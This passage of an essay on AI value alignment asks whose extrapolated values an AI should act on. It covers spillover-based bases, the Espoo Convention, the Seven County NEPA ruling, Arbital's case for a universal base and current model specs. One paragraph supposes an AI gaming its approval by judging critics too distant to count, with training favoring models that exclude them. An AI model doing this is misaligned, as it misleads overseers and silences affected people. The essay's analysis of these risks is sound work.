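The AI would also need to know which animals can suffer. Moret would include every being with a non-negligible chance of sentience, on the grounds that some chance of harm is worse than none. The result can depend heavily on the probability of sentience the AI assigns. Suppose flooding a meadow is worth 10 units to the town and would kill two million insects. If each insect has a 1 percent chance of being sentient and would lose 0.001 units if it is, the expected loss is 20 units and the AI should not flood the meadow. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the expected loss is 2 units and the AI should flood it. Nobody today can tell which figure is closer to the truth.

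### Who makes the estimate

Whoever estimates the reach of a choice therefore decides whose values count. If the AI makes that estimate, any mistake in its model of whom the choice affects is also a mistake about whose values count.

Suppose the barrier costs 100, is worth 60 to the town and is certain to prevent 50 in damage to the city. The AI's flood model wrongly puts the chance of water reaching the city at only 30 percent, so the AI counts the city's benefit as 15. That makes the total benefit 75, which is less than the cost, and the AI doesn't build. People in the city may not learn that there was a choice until they are flooded.

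The AI could also have a reason to get the footprint wrong. In the park example, 140 residents wanted design A and 60 wanted design B. If the AI's developers reward it for decisions that its base approves of, it can raise its approval by finding a better design, or by judging that most of the 60 live slightly too far away to matter. Moret's easily pleased minds are an extreme case of the same problem, in which an AI does better by changing the base than by serving it. The AI could misjudge the footprint without planning any deception. If several models of how far noise travels fit the evidence equally well, training could favor the one that leaves out the most critics.

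Asking people to report their own stakes would not solve this. Goodin warns that they would exaggerate to gain more influence. A more promising safeguard is to have someone other than the AI estimate the footprint, publish the estimate before the decision and let people who were left out challenge it. When influence is weighted by stake, it also makes sense to include doubtful cases, because wrongly leaving someone out can do far more damage than wrongly including someone.

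Governments already do something like this. The Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty on environmental assessment, applies when a country plans a project, such as a large dam, that is likely to cause significant harm across a border. The country must notify the neighbors it expects to affect and give their public a chance to comment. If the two governments disagree about whether significant harm is likely, either can take the question to an inquiry commission, so the country planning the dam isn't the only judge of how far its effects reach. But that country still makes the final decision, so the convention gives foreigners much less than a place in an extrapolation base would.

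### A railway in Utah

American courts have had to decide how far an agency must trace the effects of a project. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement for certain projects that they build, fund or approve. According to a Supreme Court opinion reproduced in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*, the statement must cover the project's significant environmental effects and identify feasible alternatives that could reduce them.

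The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would connect the oil fields of Utah's Uinta Basin to the national network. KUNC's *Supreme Court backs Utah oil railroad expansion* (2025) reports that the project was meant to quadruple oil production there. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that regulates railways, approved the line without fully analyzing the effects of more drilling at one end and more refining at the other. A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued, and an appeals court ruled that the Board should have studied those effects more thoroughly.

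In May 2025, the Supreme Court reversed that ruling eight to none in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. As SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* summarizes the holding, NEPA did not require the Board to consider the effects of other projects upstream or downstream "separate in time or place" from the railway. The justices split five to three on why the appeals court was wrong, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of NEPA Review* (2025).

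The Court also told judges to defer to agencies on such matters and accept their choices "so long as they fall within a broad zone of reasonableness", a passage the Surface Transportation Board quotes in its statement on the ruling. The Board had both approved the railway and decided how far to trace its effects. An agency that does both has an incentive to stop tracing early, which is the same problem as letting an AI define its own electorate.

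There are good reasons to stop tracing a choice's effects at some point. KUNC reports that supporters say narrower reviews would speed up development. Long chains of prediction are also unreliable. If a harm depends on five steps that each have an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, it has only about a 33 percent chance of happening. An AI could count such a harm at a third of its full size, whereas a court must either require an agency to study it or not.

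How much of the harm from oil wells to attribute to the railway also depends on who would make the later decisions about the wells. If the AI would review every well and reject those that did more harm than good, it could approve the railway without counting harm from the rejected wells. But if nobody would review the wells, or if reviewers would consider them one at a time and find each too small to matter, the railway decision might be the only one in which people living near the wells had enough at stake to be consulted.

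## Whether to build the rule in or let everyone's extrapolated values choose it

An AI's builders could arrive at a spillover rule in two ways. They could write it into the AI, choosing the definition of an effect and the threshold for admitting people. Or they could start the AI with a universal base of all living humans and let those people's extrapolated values decide whether to adopt such a rule. Either way, the town, the city and the farmer might end up deciding the height of the flood barrier, but the two approaches differ in who can change the rule if it turns out to be bad.

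CEV leaves room for local decisions. Yudkowsky meant it only as an initial dynamic, a first procedure whose main task is to find out what people would like to run next. They might choose a constitution, a legislative procedure or some other kind of AI. The idealized people could also agree that those who live along a river should decide about it, and the AI would then extrapolate only those residents' values when making decisions about that river.

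### The one-way hatch

The most local arrangement would be an AI that followed each person's volition separately. Yudkowsky thought this might be sensible eventually but was a bad way to start. The builders would first have to define an individual and decide what happens when two people's wishes conflict. A mistake in these rules would be permanent, because nobody's volition would have authority over them. He called the move from collective to individual volition a "one-way hatch", because a collective procedure can hand power to individuals, but they can't later rewrite the rule that divides them.

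Chimpanzees are one of his examples. If the base includes all humans, those humans can decide later whether to admit chimpanzees, but the builders of an individual arrangement would have to get the answer right at the start.

The correspondent who had worried about fundamental rights concluded that he was a libertarian and was uneasy that CEV could coerce people. Yudkowsky replied that he would start with individuals if the situation were reversed, so that individuals could later form a collective but a collective could never give way to individuals. He wanted a starting point that people could still correct. He had once opposed one person having even the slightest effect on another without consent, but he was no longer sure this was right.

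His argument rests on three premises:

- The builders may write bad rules at the start.
- A collective procedure can change any of its rules, including the one that makes it collective.
- Separate volitions can't change the rules that separate them.

The risk of bad rules is greater with spillover-sized bases than with a universal one, because the builders have more to define. In addition to a living human and a method of extrapolation, which a universal base also requires, they have to define an effect, a baseline, a threshold and the boundary between one choice and the next.

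The premise about separate volitions is harder to apply here. Changing the spillover rule would affect everyone whose rivers, parks and factories it governs. If the AI applied the rule to the question of whether to keep it, nearly everyone would therefore be in the base for that choice. This could correct a threshold that was too high, because someone who loses too little from each of a thousand decisions to take part in any of them may still lose enough in total to take part in a decision about the threshold.

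This works only if the builders let the AI reconsider the rule. Even then, it can fail if the rule is wrong about what counts as an effect. Suppose a million people torment conscious programs on their own computers, as in Yudkowsky's example, and everyone else wants a rule against it. An AI that ignored external preferences would consult only the million owners about the new rule, and they would keep the old one, so the mistake would not be corrected.

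Even if a universal majority can hand power to smaller groups, it may not want to. Yudkowsky admitted that if 80 percent of extrapolated humanity formed one bloc, it might vote to exclude the other 20 percent. A universal base could therefore also exclude people irreversibly, since they could not vote themselves back in.

He also thought that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard. An AI that began with local bases and one that began with a universal base might each find that people wanted to keep what it had started with. In that case, asking each AI whether its builders had chosen well would not settle which starting point was better.

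### Why Arbital starts with the living

Arbital's case for a universal base rests partly on what people could agree on before the AI exists. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron might still agree to let an AI work it out from the evidence. Similarly, Alice may expect her extrapolated values to differ from Bob's, but would find it hard to persuade Carol and Dennis that an AI should follow hers and not his. Extrapolating everyone's values is a Schelling point, an option people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out.

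"Everyone affected" is also a simple phrase, but it doesn't define a clear group. Two towns could both accept it and still disagree about whether $10 or $20 of flood damage is enough to count someone as affected. A universal base avoids this dispute because it doesn't require a threshold.

A commenter beneath the article doubts that the living stand out so clearly. The commenter argues that an agreement meant to prevent conflict would naturally give each person enough influence that nobody gains by breaking it. Equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators. By the same reasoning, a town that now decides on its own park would give up less if the AI kept park decisions local than if it consulted the whole world. This test might therefore favor a spillover rule for such decisions.

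Arbital gives three answers to the question of why the base leaves out other mammals:

- Including them might be a mistake, and building it in could make it permanent. If they belong in the base, humans who thought about it for long enough would add them.
- Extrapolated animals might want terrible things. They could outvote humans and choose a world in which the animals alive today rule over other animals that suffer.
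- Some people may not care about animals even after reflection. The builders have no special reason to side with those who do, who can spend some of their own influence on protecting animals.

The Arbital article concedes that the possibility of error and the strangeness of animals' wishes, taken alone, would equally justify extrapolating only the values of the people who built the AI, since the rest of humanity could always be included later if the builders' extrapolated values favored it. The article therefore relies on fairness between people, and adds that animals don't fund the project, permit it or get angry about being left out.

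One reason to include the dead is that some of them contributed. Arbital's example is I. J. Good, a British mathematician who wrote about superintelligent machines in the 1960s. Another is that their values would be less alien than those of animals. But the living can add the dead if a large majority wants to, and the dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, can't object if the builders leave them out.

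Babies and remote tribes can't rebuke anyone either, so Arbital's case for including them has to rest on other reasons. They are powerless but alive, and ignoring them seems worse than ignoring the dead. They also have relatives who might take offense, and they will live in the future that the AI shapes. Animals will live in that future too, so the line between babies and animals looks drawn more for convenience than for moral reasons.

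### When most people turn out to be selfish

Leaving corrections to humanity's extrapolated values works only if those values are decent enough to make them. Yudkowsky's worry that most people might stay unkind even after reflection appears on Arbital as the "selfish bastards" problem. In this scenario, 90 percent of people would allow conscious artificial beings to be owned as slaves, provided they themselves were among the owners. The AI's builders could hardly defend going along with this as fair, since it would be grossly unfair to the slaves.

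In 2004 Yudkowsky suggested a "Last Judge", one trusted person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or stop it. Although he opposed adjusting CEV to get a better result, he thought the builders could refuse to run it. Even looking at the outcome is risky, because future moral progress may horrify whoever looks. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build such an AI, see a future without glorious deaths in battle, and feel tempted to override it.

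The article proposes a check in stages that would rely on extrapolated values instead of one person's reaction:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth, as though there were no check.
2. It extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed, and works out whether they would accept the result. They can't amend it.
3. If they would accept it, the AI acts on it.
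4. If not, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out the parts of people's thinking that would disregard others if they had unchecked power.
5. If the contributors would accept this version, the AI acts on it. Otherwise it shuts down safely.

The AI also has to ignore some strategic thinking, so that contributors can't reject the original result just because they expect to prefer the revised one. The revision is meant to be hard to complain about, because a person who would have excluded everyone else, given the chance, has no good reason to object when the builders exclude that part of him.

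This check protects against horrors more than against meddling. The contributors would presumably reject a world of slaves, but they might accept one in which distant strangers can forbid naked swimming in the town's lake. The check is also easier to apply to one plan for the whole world than to a rule that draws a new base for every river and park. The contributors would have to either judge that rule before seeing most of its results or approve each decision separately, which would give a small group a veto over everybody's local affairs.

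### Whether a majority would let go

The strongest reason for building the rule in is that a universal base might never adopt it. In Janeba's model of moral disagreement, a conservative majority uses a national vote to ban what it dislikes, even though the ban barely affects its own members. Extrapolated majorities might do the same wherever their disapproval survived reflection.

Whether people's extrapolated values would choose the rule depends on what the AI asks them. Imagine 100 communities of equal size, each with an unusual custom that is worth 60 units to it. Every community dislikes each of the other 99 customs by half a unit. If the communities vote on whether to keep each custom, one at a time, every custom loses by 99 to 1. Each community then gains 49.5 units because the other customs are gone, but loses 60 because its own is gone too. If the AI instead asked whether each community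 should decide its own customs, all 100 would say yes.

If each community disliked every other community's custom by one unit, it would gain 99 units from the bans and lose 60, so the communities would keep the bans. If only one community had an unusual custom, the other 99 would have no selfish reason to leave it alone, because they would have no customs of their own to protect. A universal base is therefore more likely to leave customs to each community when almost everyone belongs to a minority on some issue. A small group that differs from everyone else has the most to gain from a rule that the builders put in beforehand.

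Yudkowsky replies that people who want such protections built in would be ruling everyone else. "Either humanity has the power of determination, or the programmers do," he told the libertarian correspondent. Building in local choice imposes it on everyone who, after reflection, would rather decide together. He accepts that choosing a universal base is also a decision the builders make for everyone, but he thinks it leaves more for humanity to settle.

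The builders could try to combine the two routes. For ordinary decisions, the AI would use a base matched to each decision's spillovers, while a universal base, with external preferences included, could amend that rule. Everyone else could then overrule the million computer owners, but a majority that wanted to close the lake could also abolish local choice.

Requiring a larger majority for amendments would help with this but would also protect mistakes. If an amendment needed the support of 90 percent of extrapolated humanity, a bloc of 80 percent couldn't exclude the remaining 20 percent. But if 80 percent wanted to free the conscious programs and 20 percent objected, the same requirement would keep the programs enslaved.

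### Many bases and one mistake

Another reason to build the rule in is that nobody knows how to extrapolate values, and the AI's method may be faulty. Using many separate bases might confine a mistake about one valley to that valley, while one bad result from a universal base could affect every decision in the world.

The closest published argument concerns today's language models. *Positive Alignment* warns of a "values chokepoint", which arises when the institution that trains a model gives it a single framework of values before anyone else can adapt it. As a remedy, it proposes decentralized alignment, in which many organizations and communities shape and oversee AI systems.

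Suppose an extrapolation has a 10 percent chance of going badly wrong. A universal base then carries a 10 percent chance of disaster for everyone. If 100 communities each have their own base and their errors are independent, about ten will suffer a disaster, but the chance that all 100 will is practically zero. The average number of people harmed is the same in both cases, but with separate bases about 90 communities could still notice and help.

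The errors would probably not be independent, because one AI would be extrapolating everyone by the same method. Suppose there is an 8 percent chance of a flaw in the method, which would ruin every result, and a further 2 percent chance of a separate mistake in each base. A universal base then goes wrong a little under 10 percent of the time. With 100 local bases, they all go wrong at once about 8 percent of the time, so dividing the world into 100 parts removes less than a fifth of the risk of a general disaster.

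Dividing the base also makes a disaster somewhere more likely. If each of the 100 communities has an independent 10 percent chance of error, an error in at least one is almost certain. That would be tolerable if the harm stayed there, but a community whose AI had misjudged its values might release something that spread. A correct spillover rule would include outsiders in such a decision, so containing the damage depends on the AI tracing effects correctly. Choices that affect the whole world, including how to build the next AI, would still have a single base.

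Yudkowsky's safeguard against faulty extrapolation was to have the AI leave the problem alone, call a programmer or shut down if people's volitions were too chaotic to predict. Builders could use this safeguard with either kind of base, but it doesn't help when the AI is confident and wrong.

### Local choice in present-day AI

Some current proposals and company documents resemble parts of these designs, but none has an AI extrapolate people's values, combine the results and act on them. They deal with what people want or endorse now, or with standards a developer has written.

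*Positive Alignment* is closer to local bases than to a universal one. It describes a system in which small language models, each representing a community or outlook, connect to a general model, so that developers can add a community without retraining the general model. It also describes a market in values, where a parent could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, or the members of an online forum could choose how strict its AI should be. Groups that disagreed could copy a set of values, change it and leave.

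People would enter these groups by joining or making a purchase, not because a particular choice affected them. That suits an online forum, whose rules matter mostly to its members. It would help little with the flood barrier, because the town could adapt an AI to its own values without involving the city. The proposal includes arbitration between AI systems with different values, but it is closer to Oates's local governments, which each serve their own residents, than to Olson's units, which expand to include everyone who benefits.

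The proposal draws on work by Joel Leibo and others. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) treats much disagreement as irreducible because people have different interests and ways of life. It describes progress as "sewing the quilt", the practical work of finding arrangements under which people can live together. It cites the persistence of deep disagreement throughout history as a reason not to expect people to converge on one vision. But this is evidence about real people, who never had the knowledge or time for reflection that CEV imagines. If deep disagreement would persist among idealized people too, the people in a universal base would agree on little, which would protect the swimmers but leave the height of the barrier unsettled.

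AI companies already leave some choices to the people who use their models. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public document about how it wants its models to behave, on October 29, 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the limits, software developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within what both allow. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that minimizing harm is among the Spec's five main values and that OpenAI admits its current models don't yet fully reflect the document.

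The revised Spec moves slightly toward following a person's volition, as in the example of Fred and his boxes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the model should check with a person who might not endorse his own request on reflection. It would ask Fred whether he really wanted box A, whereas an AI following his volition might simply give him box B. Mowshowitz also notes that controlling and communicating side effects is now a principle that users can override, although the Spec's absolute limits remain the same.

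OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, published before the October revision, says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and not one for its models to pursue autonomously.

*Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, distinguishes the people Claude takes instructions from and the wider group whose interests it should consider. Claude takes instructions from its "principals": Anthropic, businesses that build products on Claude, and users. Users may decide matters "within their own life and purview". Claude should also care about other people's well-being, but it doesn't act for them. When it negotiates for a user, for example, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests.

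If the town council used Claude to plan its barrier, the council would be a principal. Claude would be expected to consider harm to the city, but the city's residents, who would not be principals, could not instruct it to plan a higher barrier. An extrapolation base that included everyone the barrier affects would give those residents a share in choosing its height.
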